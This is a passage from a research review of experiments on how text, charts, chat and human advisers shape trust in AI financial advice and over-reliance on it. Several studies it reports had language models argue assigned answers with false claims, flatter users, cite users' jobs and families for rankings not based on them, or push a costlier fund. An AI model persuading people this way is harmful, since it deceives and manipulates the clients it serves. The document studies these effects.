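Dwiyanti and colleagues expected text and charts to work well together because a theory of multimedia learning holds that people understand words with pictures better than either alone. The fact-checking experiment only partly supports this. Adding words to charts raised accuracy by 11 to 17 points, but adding charts to words made almost no difference. Accuracy was 0.3 points lower with audio and charts than with audio alone, and 2.4 points higher with text and charts than with text alone, both well within the margin of error. The gain over charts alone therefore came from the words, which a designer who compared the combination only with charts would miss.

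*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best comprehension test of the idea. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, used to calculate how observing one of them changes the probabilities of the others. One network in the study concerned an invented skin disease that people might get from visiting a beach or using a sunscreen. Common sense was little help because the disease was fictional and the researchers made two versions with different correct answers.

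The 124 participants saw the diagram either plain, with a written explanation, with colours and animation, or with both. The written and visual explanations contained almost the same information. Where the text stated that an observation "greatly increases" the probability of the disease, the visual version coloured it dark green. Participants earned 25 pence for each correct answer.

People did better with all three kinds of explanation than with the plain diagram on questions about how much an observation mattered, which path its effect took, and how it changed the weight of other observations. As an example of the last, peeling skin is weaker evidence of the disease once a genetic mutation already accounts for the peeling. Combining words and pictures was significantly better than words alone on questions about paths, and significantly better than pictures alone on questions about how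 much an observation mattered. The combination was not significantly better than both words alone and pictures alone on any one type of question.

That pattern fits the formats, since a path is easier to follow along coloured arrows, while a phrase such as "moderately increases" is easier to remember than a shade of green. One well-chosen format may be enough if a service knows which question its users have, but offering both makes sense if their questions vary. However, the study had only 30 to 32 people in each group, so it could have missed smaller benefits of combining the formats.

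Nyberg and colleagues also selected fairly capable people. Everyone had to answer at least half of the tutorial questions correctly, and 55 people who began the study did not reach the main part because they failed, dropped out or ran out of time. Of those who remained, 109 had a university degree, and nearly half had no experience of Bayesian networks. Participants were not given advice to accept or reject, so the study shows that people can learn from such explanations but not that they would use what they learned to catch an error.

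A second format also has drawbacks for some users. In the chronic-pain study, people who enjoy effortful thinking rated the combination about four points out of 100 lower than a single format for trust, transparency and usefulness. People who enjoy it less rated the combination slightly higher. Both groups still preferred having both formats. Extra material also takes time. Doctors spent 43 seconds on an X-ray with text and a heat map, compared with 36 seconds with no explanation. An ordinary client may not think the extra checking is worth the effort.

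The X-ray study contains the most serious exception. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heat map than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with a heat map and text together, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When a correct finding came with a poor explanation, accuracy was 5.7 points higher with text alone than with the combination. The combination made doctors respond more to the quality of the explanation, which is useful only if bad advice tends to come with bad explanations.

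When an AI's finding on an X-ray is wrong, its explanation is usually poor too. The radiologists gave much lower scores to explanations of wrong findings. Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover the whole range of scores, so mismatches between findings and explanations may be rarer in ordinary use than in their study. In savings advice, mismatches could be common. A robo-adviser can report a client's age, goal and two-year horizon correctly and still put too much of the money in shares, because its rules give the horizon too little weight. A chart and a paragraph would then repeat the same true facts in support of the same unsuitable plan. The client would probably learn more from a single number, such as how much the plan could lose in a bad year, which they could compare with what they can afford to lose.

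## How conversation changes trust and persuasion

Even without a conversation, a written explanation can make wrong advice harder to reject, as it did for the doctors reading X-rays. A chat adds a tone, a chance for users to argue back and sometimes compliments. Any of these could make people more willing to follow advice. Designers need to know which ones do, because some are easier to remove than others. A robo-adviser could drop its emojis with little loss, but a chat that couldn't answer objections would be of little use.

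| Possible mechanism | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like manner | A friendly chat raises trust and acceptance even if it explains nothing | Direct tests, with conflicting results |
| Fluent wording taken as competence | Polished reasons persuade people whether or not they are true | Inferred from comparisons that changed other things too |
| Replies that meet objections | People who argue with a chat change their minds more than people who read the same arguments | Inferred from the advantage of chat over a bare hint |
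| Flattery | Praise makes agreement more likely | Correlation only |
| Reasons tied to the user's life | The same evidence persuades more when the chat links it to the user's job, income or family | Direct test |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | People feel they understand more, do no better when tested, and accept more bad advice | Suggested after the fact |

A chatbot's manner is the easiest factor to test, because a designer can add a name or a smiley without changing the advice. The effects of fluency and of replies to objections are hard to separate, since a chat that answers more objections also produces more polished prose.

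### Turning a questionnaire into a chat

Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, turned a robo-adviser's online form into a chat with the same questions in the same order. The chat came before the recommendation and did not explain it, so a better explanation could not account for any effect on acceptance. The participants in all four studies were active private investors, probably more experienced than someone opening a first savings plan.

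In the first study, 307 people used either the form, a plain chat, or a chat that also showed emoticons and replied with phrases such as "Great, thanks!" They then rated their affective trust, which is the feeling that the adviser cares about them rather than the belief that it is competent. Trust averaged 3.27 out of 7 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the friendly chat. Turn-taking alone therefore raised trust, and the friendly touches raised it further. Chat users also thought better of the firm's intentions.

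The other three studies compared the form with the friendly chat and measured people's behavior. In one, 309 people decided how much of 100,000 virtual coins to let the robo-adviser invest, with a small chance of receiving real money if the investment did well. Chat users handed over 63% on average and form users 56%. Among chat users, 19% handed over everything, compared with 8% of form users.

The most worrying result came from 154 people who were offered a portfolio opposite to their attitude to risk. Cautious investors were offered mostly shares, and bold ones a plan that mainly protected their capital. The acceptance rate was 73% among those who had used the chat, compared with 40% among those who had used the form. The definition of wrong advice was crude, since someone only slightly bolder than average was offered the most cautious plan and might reasonably have liked it. But random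 assignment should have spread such people evenly between the chat and the form, so they are unlikely to explain the 33-point gap.

No group in that study received suitable advice, so Hildebrand and Bergner could not test whether the chat made people worse at telling good plans from bad. It probably did, because the chat raised acceptance of unsuitable plans by 33 points and could not have raised acceptance of suitable plans as much if form users would already have accepted more than two-thirds of them. In that case, the gap between acceptance of good and bad advice would have narrowed.

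In the last study, 259 people first learned that an ideal portfolio had 30% in actively managed funds. The robo-adviser then suggested holding more of these funds, which charge higher fees. On average, form users put about 33% of their portfolio in these funds and chat users about 42%. Some participants saw a prominent warning that the system might act in the interest of the company behind it. Among chat users, the average was 40% with the warning and 44% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

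Hildebrand and Bergner argue that affective trust caused the changes in behaviour. Their statistical models fit that account, but they measured trust after people had made their decisions, and someone who has just handed over money may rate the adviser more warmly to be consistent with that choice. One of the trust statements was that the system had shown "a warm and caring attitude", and a chat that says thank you would score well on that almost by definition. The chat also took 288 seconds on average, compared with 162 for the form, and people may value advice more when they have put more effort into getting it.

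### When a human-like adviser gets fewer questions

Human-like design can also put people off asking for advice. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, built a robo-adviser called Charles, with a portrait and a chat window, for a trading game with six artificial assets. Charles always recommended the strategy with the highest expected profit. The researchers measured the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen:

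disposition effect = share of gains sold − share of losses sold

In the first experiment, run in Karlsruhe with 193 people, those without an adviser sold 20% of their gains and 14% of their losses, an effect of 0.06. Those with Charles sold 16% and 23%, an effect of −0.07, and earned slightly more in the game.

The second experiment, with 388 people from a Munich participant pool, compared Charles with a plain version that gave the same advice but had only a "Recommendation" button. When people had to ask for advice, they asked Charles 3.1 times on average and pressed the button 5.5 times. About 30% never asked Charles, while 13% never pressed the button. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

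Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help can feel like admitting incompetence or giving up control. Typing a request also takes more effort than pressing a button, but they doubt this was the cause, because Charles's users sent about as many messages in total, counting small talk. The harm was modest at most. The disposition effect was slightly stronger with Charles, but the evidence for this was marginal, and the two groups earned about the same. The difference in the disposition effect disappeared when both versions gave advice automatically in every round.

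These results can fit with those of Hildebrand and Bergner, whose participants received a recommendation without having to ask. A human-like manner may make people more willing to accept advice when it is given unprompted, but less willing to ask for it. If people are also reluctant to ask questions about a recommendation, a savings client might accept a friendly robo-adviser's plan without asking the question that would have exposed its flaw.

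*Differences in Investment Behavior* (Eichler and Schwab, 2025) found no significant difference in trust between a static robo-adviser, a conversational one and a human adviser, but it is weaker evidence. Eichler and Schwab showed 165 US adults short videos of the advisers, then asked them to imagine investing up to 1,000 dollars with each. Nobody used an adviser, and watching someone else's chat may not create much of a bond. Eichler and Schwab also describe their measure as affective trust, but the statements in the measure concerned the adviser's track record, future use and thoroughness. These are closer to confidence in the adviser's competence, which a few friendly messages might not change.

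### Arguing with an assistant that may be wrong

People using these robo-advisers had little opportunity to dispute a recommendation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments in which participants could dispute the advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The psychology students in the first three experiments got about half the questions right.

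Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false claims if necessary. The first four conversations gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer.

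In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they switched to the adviser's answer in 95% of cases if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. About 40% might have switched by chance, since they were unsure. Repeated errors made the adviser less persuasive, but most students still followed it.

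The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The switching rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's track record no longer made much difference.

The third experiment made persuasion harder. For each of 420 students, the fifth question was one they had already answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the adviser supported the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a hint that the other answer was correct, with no reason given. Of the students who had a conversation, 42% gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the hint. About 3% would have switched by chance.

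| How often people gave up a correct answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Chat, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

When people weren't shown the correct answers, an assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of them. The figure was lower for the assistant that had always been right, but chance could explain the difference. Seeing the correct answers helped people discount a bad adviser in both the chat and hint formats. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that a good record increased persuasion more in chat than with hints. Chat itself seems to have made advice more persuasive, in addition to any effect of what people had learned about the adviser's accuracy.

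The comparison between 42% and 17% is between a conversation and a bare hint, so it does not show that chat is more persuasive than a chart. A graphical explanation gives reasons, which the hint did not. The conversation added reasons, length and the chance to reply all at once. A fairer test would give one group the assistant's best argument as a fixed page, another group the same argument as a chart, and a third group the chat.

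These advisers were also instructed to argue a side. An ordinary assistant gives its best answer, so it should be wrong less often and might back down more readily. But a chat assistant that explains another model's prediction is somewhat like these advisers, because it gives reasons for a conclusion it did not reach.

### Where conversation helped people spot errors

The third experiment also contains a result in favour of conversation. In the first four rounds, among people who did not see the correct answers, chat users who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hint users switched 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so only chat users switched more often when they should have. When two parties disagree about a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right, so these rates correspond to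 a RAIR of 81% and an RSR of 52% for chat, and a RAIR of 25% and an RSR of 68% for hints.

One likely reason is that students can catch a bad argument more easily than a bad conclusion, because the argument may contradict something they know. A student who sees only "the correct answer is A" has nothing to check. However, the result is exploratory, and the same experiment showed no clear advantage for true answers in the first conversation alone.

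The advantage also depended on how confident people were initially. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated that someone 50% confident in their answer was about equally likely to accept a true or a false argument from the AI. At 90% confidence, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. Non-experts are often unsure, which is why they want advice. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

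Even people who rejected false arguments did not become more suspicious of the adviser. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A savings client who corrects one odd statement about fees might still accept the next one.

### The comparison with human persuaders

The participants in the fourth experiment were adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Some received advice from GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to defend a given answer. Everyone who received advice learned the correct answers as they went along.

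Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead in first conversations where the two sides disagreed, succeeding in 83% of cases compared with 50% for humans. On the final question, the AI succeeded 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had a mixed one. For humans, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

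Of the people the AI advised, 94% correctly identified it as an AI, so mistaking it for a person does not explain why they followed it. Its human-like manner may still have had an effect, because people can respond socially to something they know is a machine, but the finding makes fluent wording or real knowledge a more likely cause. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Human persuaders often weakened their case when defending a true answer. They made false statements in 35% of these conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with 5% for the AI.

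The AI both sounded competent and was competent, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A direct test would keep the facts and arguments the same and vary only the quality of the writing.

Humans were also poor at defending answers they did not believe. When they had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. This gives listeners some protection against false answers. An AI can argue for whatever it is instructed to. GPT-4.5, used in the earlier experiments, sometimes gave up a false position, but GPT-5 never explicitly did so in 702 conversations.

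### Flattery and answers to objections

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the odds of eventual agreement were about two and a half times as high, after controlling for features of the participant's own opening message. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and an assistant may praise people who already seem open to its view. Even if flattery helps, an AI can evidently persuade without much of it. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and it still persuaded people more often than humans did.

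There is less support for the idea that conversations persuade people by answering their objections. If that were true, we might expect longer conversations to succeed more often. Length made no clear difference in the third and fourth experiments, and longer conversations succeeded slightly less often in the second. This is weak evidence against the idea, because stubborn people also have longer conversations.

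People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in the topic were not, even though they got more questions right at first. A willingness to work through the argument may therefore protect a client more than some knowledge of finance does.

### Personal style and personal reasons

Chat assistants can increasingly tailor financial advice to the user. In June 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". *Annie, Are You Okay?*, published in September 2026, tested two kinds of tailoring separately. Style-based personalisation adjusted the AI's tone, punctuation and reply length to the user's personality. Context-based personalisation tied each argument to facts about the user, such as their job, age, income or values.

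The 240 participants had all invested in shares before. They ranked three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The AI defended one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers chose in rotation, regardless of the participant's circumstances. It used the same evidence about the companies in every version.

When the AI gave reasons related to people's lives, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't, and they moved closer to the AI's ranking. When the AI matched people's style, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% when it didn't, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Style may still have a small effect, but personal reasons mattered more. When the AI tailored neither its reasons nor its style, 27% of people still changed their ranking.

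Personal reasons did not make people rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or correct, but people did report feeling more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46). Noticing the influence evidently did not prevent it. Participants whose first ranking differed most from the AI's moved furthest towards it, even though they were less likely to think its ranking was right.

Less experienced investors said the AI had influenced them more, and they gained more confidence from the conversation. They also changed their rankings more often (52% compared with 39%), although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

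None of the six rankings was objectively right, so the experiment measures influence and cannot show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Its main lesson is that the AI cited people's jobs and family circumstances to defend a ranking that was not based on those facts. A client who reads similar reasons for a savings plan cannot tell from the wording whether the recommendation was based on the facts it cites.

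### Feeling that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth could lead to over-reliance more indirectly. Psychologists usually demonstrate the illusion by asking people how well they understand something familiar, such as a zip, and then having them explain step by step how it works. People tend to rate their understanding lower afterwards, because trying to explain it exposed gaps they had not noticed. Someone using a chat may not discover those gaps, because they can ask why a plan contains so few shares, read a smooth answer and move on without having to reconstruct the reasoning.

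The evidence for this is circumstantial. The illusion is only one possible reason for the over-reliance in the loan experiment, and the study of generated text for charts measured participants' sense of understanding but did not test their actual understanding.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people became much more confident after the conversations but no more accurate. Average confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy could not have risen much, because the adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time. Being confident in an answer is also different from believing one could explain it.

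Dialogue does not always inflate people's sense of what they know. In the income-prediction study by Mindlin and colleagues, people who chose their own questions learned more but did not rate their understanding any higher.

Researchers could test this directly by presenting the same reasons in a chat, a fixed text or a chart. Participants would rate their understanding of the advice, explain it in their own words and rate their understanding again. They would then judge a mixture of good and bad recommendations. If chat is risky because it creates an illusion of understanding, chat users' ratings should fall the most after they try to explain the advice, and asking people to explain advice before they decide should make them less likely to accept bad advice.

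### When persuasion helps

The persuasiveness of chat can help when the advice is good, because people often reject sound recommendations. In the Karlsruhe experiment, participants traded better with an adviser that always recommended the best strategy.

Consider only yes-or-no cases in which the person and the adviser disagree. Let q be the share of these in which the adviser is right. Let a be the share of people who switch when it is right, and b the share who switch when it is wrong. Then:

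change in correct answers per disagreement = q × a − (1 − q) × b

If people are equally likely to switch to the adviser's answer whether it is right or wrong, persuasion helps whenever the adviser is right in more than half of the disagreements. On yes-or-no questions, this means the adviser is more accurate overall than the person. Persuasion is therefore more likely to help non-experts than experts, provided the advice is better than their own judgment.

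More persuasion is not always better, because in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues the AI was more persuasive than humans even when its answers were false. On the final question, the AI persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false ones 63% of the time, compared with 65% and 33% for humans. The table applies those rates to advisers of different quality.

| Adviser right in this share of disagreements | Change in correct answers per 100 disagreements, AI persuader | Change in correct answers per 100 disagreements, human persuader |
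|---|---|---|
| 30% | −21 | −4 |
| 50% | +8 | +16 |
| 70% | +36 | +36 |
| 90% | +64 | +55 |

On these figures, people gain more from the AI's extra persuasiveness only if it is right in more than about 70% of disagreements. The estimates are rough, and the difference between AI and human persuaders in how much more persuasive they were when right was not statistically significant. But the pattern would apply to any adviser that is more persuasive overall without being proportionately more persuasive when it is right.

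The formula also treats every mistake as equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the AI in this example would have to be right in about 71% of disagreements to break even, instead of about 45%. The ratio of harm to good could be higher still for a client who needs their savings soon.

The condition has to hold for the particular client as well as on average. A robo-adviser might give good advice to people saving for a distant retirement but routinely recommend too many shares to people saving for a deposit. A persuasive chat would then improve the firm's average results while making things worse for the clients saving for a deposit, who would have been better off trusting their doubts.

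## The human adviser behind an automated interface

A client who doubts a fluently worded recommendation may want to ask a person about it. Many services offer access to a human adviser, but the adviser's role varies widely.

| Role | What the person does | What the person could add |
|---|---|---|
| On call | Answers when the client asks for help | Questions about circumstances the form missed |
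| Reviewer | Checks or changes recommendations before clients see them | Correction of errors, and responsibility for the result |
| Presenter | Passes on the machine's recommendation, for example by video | Reassurance, and a chance to notice that the client is confused |
| Named contact | Appears on the website but is rarely reachable | Little beyond the impression that someone is in charge |

An explanation normally uses the facts the service already has. If a client enters a ten-year horizon but forgets that they promised to help their daughter buy a flat in two years, a chart and a chat will both explain a ten-year plan. A human adviser might ask what else the money is for. A chat assistant could also ask, if designed to, but it could not take responsibility for the answer. An explanation may also expose a mistake, but someone with authority over the recommendation has to correct it.

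Human advisers do not always deliver these benefits. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) reviews a study of about 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and 800,000 clients. Clients' age, income, risk tolerance and other recorded characteristics explained only 12% of the differences in how much risk they took, while the identity of their adviser explained 22%. Some advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as their clients, such as chasing past returns. Human advice also has a fixed cost in the adviser's time, so people with small savings may not be able to afford it.

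### A banker who reviews the advice

The best field evidence concerns reviewers. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. An AI predicted whether each borrower would default. Twenty-seven bankers assessed loans before and after seeing the AI's risk rating, and made the final decision on whether to recommend them.

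The researchers next recruited customers in two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. They did not report what these customers knew about machine learning. For each of ten loans, customers had 100 euros, decided whether to invest, saw advice and decided again. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

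Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI advised alone. The bankers had changed some of the advice, so the researchers also looked at the four loans on which both groups saw identical advice. For those loans, 79% of decisions matched the advice when it came from the banker and AI together, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both, so they were probably responding to the banker rather than to the idea of two advisers combining their strengths.

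A follow-up online experiment with 87 people supports this. Everyone saw the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time, yet a banker's involvement still raised agreement by about seven points. Beforehand, participants had on average expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort and security in relying on the adviser. The banker's involvement raised this trust mainly among people who were unsure of their own decisions. Like Hildebrand and Bergner, Yang and colleagues measured trust only after people had decided, so it may partly result from following the advice.

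The researchers estimate that the bank's customers who knew of the banker's involvement ended with payoffs about 45% higher, although their logarithmic scale gives very low payoffs extra weight. But the advice was right for seven of the ten loans, so simply following it more often would raise payoffs. The researchers did not report RAIR or RSR, so their results do not show whether customers got better at spotting the three bad recommendations. They warn that a human in the process could increase over-reliance if the advice were poor.

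These customers never spoke to the banker, so they could not describe their circumstances or ask questions, and the advice was for a typical customer. Although the banker was little more to them than a name on the advice, the banker's involvement made them follow it more.

### A banker who presents the advice

Clients trusted bank advisers more when the advisers appeared by video, but seem to have followed their advice less. This is the main finding of *In Design and Humans we Trust“?*, which reports two experiments with 219 people, mostly young and recruited through a German university. The participants answered about nine of 13 finance questions correctly, so many were not complete novices.

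In one experiment, 135 people divided a fictitious 50,000 euros between shares or funds and a risk-free investment, received recommendations from robo-adviser software and then chose again. In the other, 84 people did the same task on a video call with an employee of a large German bank, who asked the software's questions, shared the screen and read out its recommendation. The researchers told these employees to keep mainly to set wording and to give no information beyond what was on the screen. Nobody pointed out to clients that the software had calculated the recommendation.

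The researchers measured how much of a person's original disagreement with the advice remained at the end:

advice discounting = distance between final and recommended portfolio ÷ distance between first and recommended portfolio

A score of 0 means following the advice fully, and 1 means ignoring it. If the advice is to put 60% in a fund and the rest in the risk-free investment, someone who first chose 20% for the fund and then moved to 40% has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

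Trust was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when people had a human adviser. Yet they also discounted the advice more, by about 16 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for the tendency of more trusting people to follow advice. They also put less of their money into risky investments, 53% compared with 59%.

The researchers attribute this to betrayal aversion. Losing money because someone let you down can hurt more than losing the same amount through bad luck, so people may avoid relying even on someone they like. The lower share in risky investments fits this account, since a client with a risk-free investment has little to lose if the adviser proves unreliable. The effect was also larger among people who scored high on discomfort with uncertainty, though that pattern was not significant in every analysis. However, the researchers did not ask participants whether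 they feared betrayal, and people may instead take fewer risks because a stranger from a bank is on the call.

The drop in acceptance is much less certain than the rise in trust. It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for personality and cultural attitudes. People in the video experiment answered questions about these a few days beforehand, while the others answered them after investing, so the adjustment may have introduced a difference. Other differences between the two separate experiments could also have contributed.

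The same study gives a reason to be careful about asking clients more questions. Before receiving advice, some participants answered 23 questions and others answered only one, about their tolerance for risk. In both versions, the software used only the answer about risk. People who answered the longer questionnaire discounted the advice by about nine points more. If a human adviser asks about a client's circumstances, the adviser or the software still has to use the answers.

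### Why a person may raise or lower acceptance

The German studies have conflicting results, and a smaller French experiment adds to the doubt that a human presence reliably makes people more willing to accept advice. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, asked 48 people 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness, a subject few of them were likely to know well. An assistant on a messaging platform offered hints and contradicted some of their answers, regardless of what those answers were. A researcher sent all the messages, following the same script, but half of the participants believed the assistant was a chatbot, while the other half knew it was a human researcher. People followed the assistant's advice 64% of the time when they thought it was a chatbot and 31% when they thought it was a person.

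Participants talking to the human also sent more messages justifying their answers (75, compared with four to the chatbot) and asking for clarification (23, compared with eight), but asked for fewer hints (18, compared with 56). A few talkative people could account for these totals, and the human also replied more slowly and in more varied wording than the chatbot. Still, the pattern suggests that people may argue more with a person and ask for less help. Similarly, the traders consulted the human-like robo-adviser Charles less often than a plain button.

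This may help to explain the difference between the bank studies. A banker's name on a written recommendation reassures customers without a social encounter, whereas a live adviser is someone to resist, impress or be wary of. But the tasks also differed, since the savings-bank customers made yes-or-no decisions about small loans while the people on video calls divided up whole portfolios. Until researchers compare a named reviewer with a live presenter on the same task, a firm cannot assume that adding either one will affect its clients as it did in these experiments.

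### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer protects clients only by finding mistakes, and the savings-bank study offers little sign that its experienced bankers could tell when the AI was wrong. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were on average three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Out of 100 loans, the bankers would therefore have been right in about 13 or 14 of the 30 disagreements and the AI in the other 16 or 17.

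The bankers saw the AI's risk rating without the reasons for it. *AI under supervision*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, asks how people can intervene effectively if they do not understand the logic of the system they monitor. Reviewers may therefore need explanations even more than clients do. But the doctors who checked AI findings on chest X-rays had explanations, and the text ones sometimes made them less likely to reject wrong findings.

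Clients can also review a recommendation themselves and adjust it before accepting it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can do this. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. For each batch of five predictions, they chose whether to receive estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

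Letting people change the algorithm's estimates made them more willing to use it. They chose it about 73% of the time, compared with 66% when they could not change the estimates. It also made them more confident, but not more accurate. Their predictions missed the true result by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept the estimates unchanged.

That loss is small. The more serious problem is that people adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the better ones. When they did adjust one of the worst, they moved it less. They had no independent way to recognise a large error, because they saw the same facts about each student that the algorithm had used and never learned the correct results.

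A client reviewing a savings plan could correct a wrong investment horizon, even if they could not judge the right share of bonds. A professional reviewer who sees only the client's questionnaire knows more about finance but cannot tell that the client entered the wrong horizon. A call would let the two combine what they know, but neither the bank customers nor the students had that option.

Reviewers who handle many cases may also stop disagreeing with the system. Staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. They see its assessment before they confirm or change it, and they don't record a judgment of their own. If a bank had staff approve robo-advice this way, it could truthfully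 tell clients that a person had checked each plan, and many would probably trust the plan more.

### An adviser with something to sell

The bad advice can also come from a human adviser. The clearest test comes from the University of Bayreuth. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice between two funds that had one objectively right answer. Participants recruited online first decided how much of 100 units to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

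final value = (amount invested per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Before growth, someone who invests 50 units has 43.7 left after A's fees and 42.7 after B's. Someone who invests 100 has 89.2 left with A and 91.2 with B. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so whatever the market does, A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units and B is better for anyone who invests more. This makes it possible to tell which advice is wrong, which is usually difficult with savings advice.

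Some investors chose without advice. Others could exchange messages with a chatbot or a human adviser randomly assigned to promote one of the providers. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked that provider. Investors with a human adviser knew that their choice affected the adviser's bonus, but not which choice would earn it. One version of the chatbot belonged to a "bank", played by another participant who could earn the same bonus, and investors knew this too.

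| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. Every kind of adviser raised this share when promoting the right product and lowered it when promoting the wrong one. The untrained advisers had the smallest effect in both cases. The professionals seem to have been better than the untrained advisers at selling the worse product, but only about 100 investors saw each version of the professionals' advice, and the evidence for the difference is weak. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI was more persuasive than ordinary people whether or not it was promoting the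 right answer.

These figures roughly indicate when a client would be better off with the bank's chatbot than with an untrained human adviser. If each promotes the better product in a share s of cases, the share of good choices is 35.2 + 54.8s per cent with the chatbot and 48.8 + 31.3s per cent with the human. The chatbot does better only if s is above about 58 per cent. A client who suspects that a firm usually pushes its most expensive product therefore has some reason to prefer the human, who is less persuasive.

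Good judgment only partly protected investors from bad advice. Among those who invested more than 66 units, 88% chose correctly without advice. That fell to 71% when an untrained human promoted the worse provider, and to 48% when the bank's chatbot did. Investors who invested less had more to gain from honest advice, because only 28% of them chose correctly without advice. That rose to 66% when an untrained human promoted the better provider, and to 86% when the bank's chatbot did.

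Telling investors that the bank had an interest in their choice made no clear difference to the chatbot's influence. Greubel and colleagues did not test human advisers who had nothing to gain, so the experiment cannot show whether a disclosed commission weakens trust in a person. The advisers also replaced the chatbot instead of checking its work, and they had the same kind of incentive as the bank. A human adviser who earns commission on a robo-adviser's recommendations would be a poor safeguard against bad ones.

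### Access to a person and the format of the explanation

No study has yet varied both the format of an explanation and access to a human adviser. Bertrand and colleagues asked Robex users in a questionnaire whether they would need a human adviser to help them choose. No adviser was available, so the answers could show whether people wanted help, but not whether they would have used it or chosen better with it.

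The form of an explanation could well affect whether clients call a human adviser. A chat that answers every question smoothly may leave clients feeling that they have no reason to call. A confusing chart might prompt more calls, in which case the worse explanation could lead to the better decision. But a chat could also encourage calls if it helps clients put a vague worry into words they can take to an adviser.

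An experiment could give people a chart or a chat, with or without a button to call an independent adviser, and make half of the recommendations unsuitable. That makes eight groups, as in Robex, but each would need several hundred people, since many participants would never press the button. Researchers would need to record who called as well as what each participant finally chose, because an adviser who corrects nine out of ten bad plans does little good if the clients with bad plans don't call.

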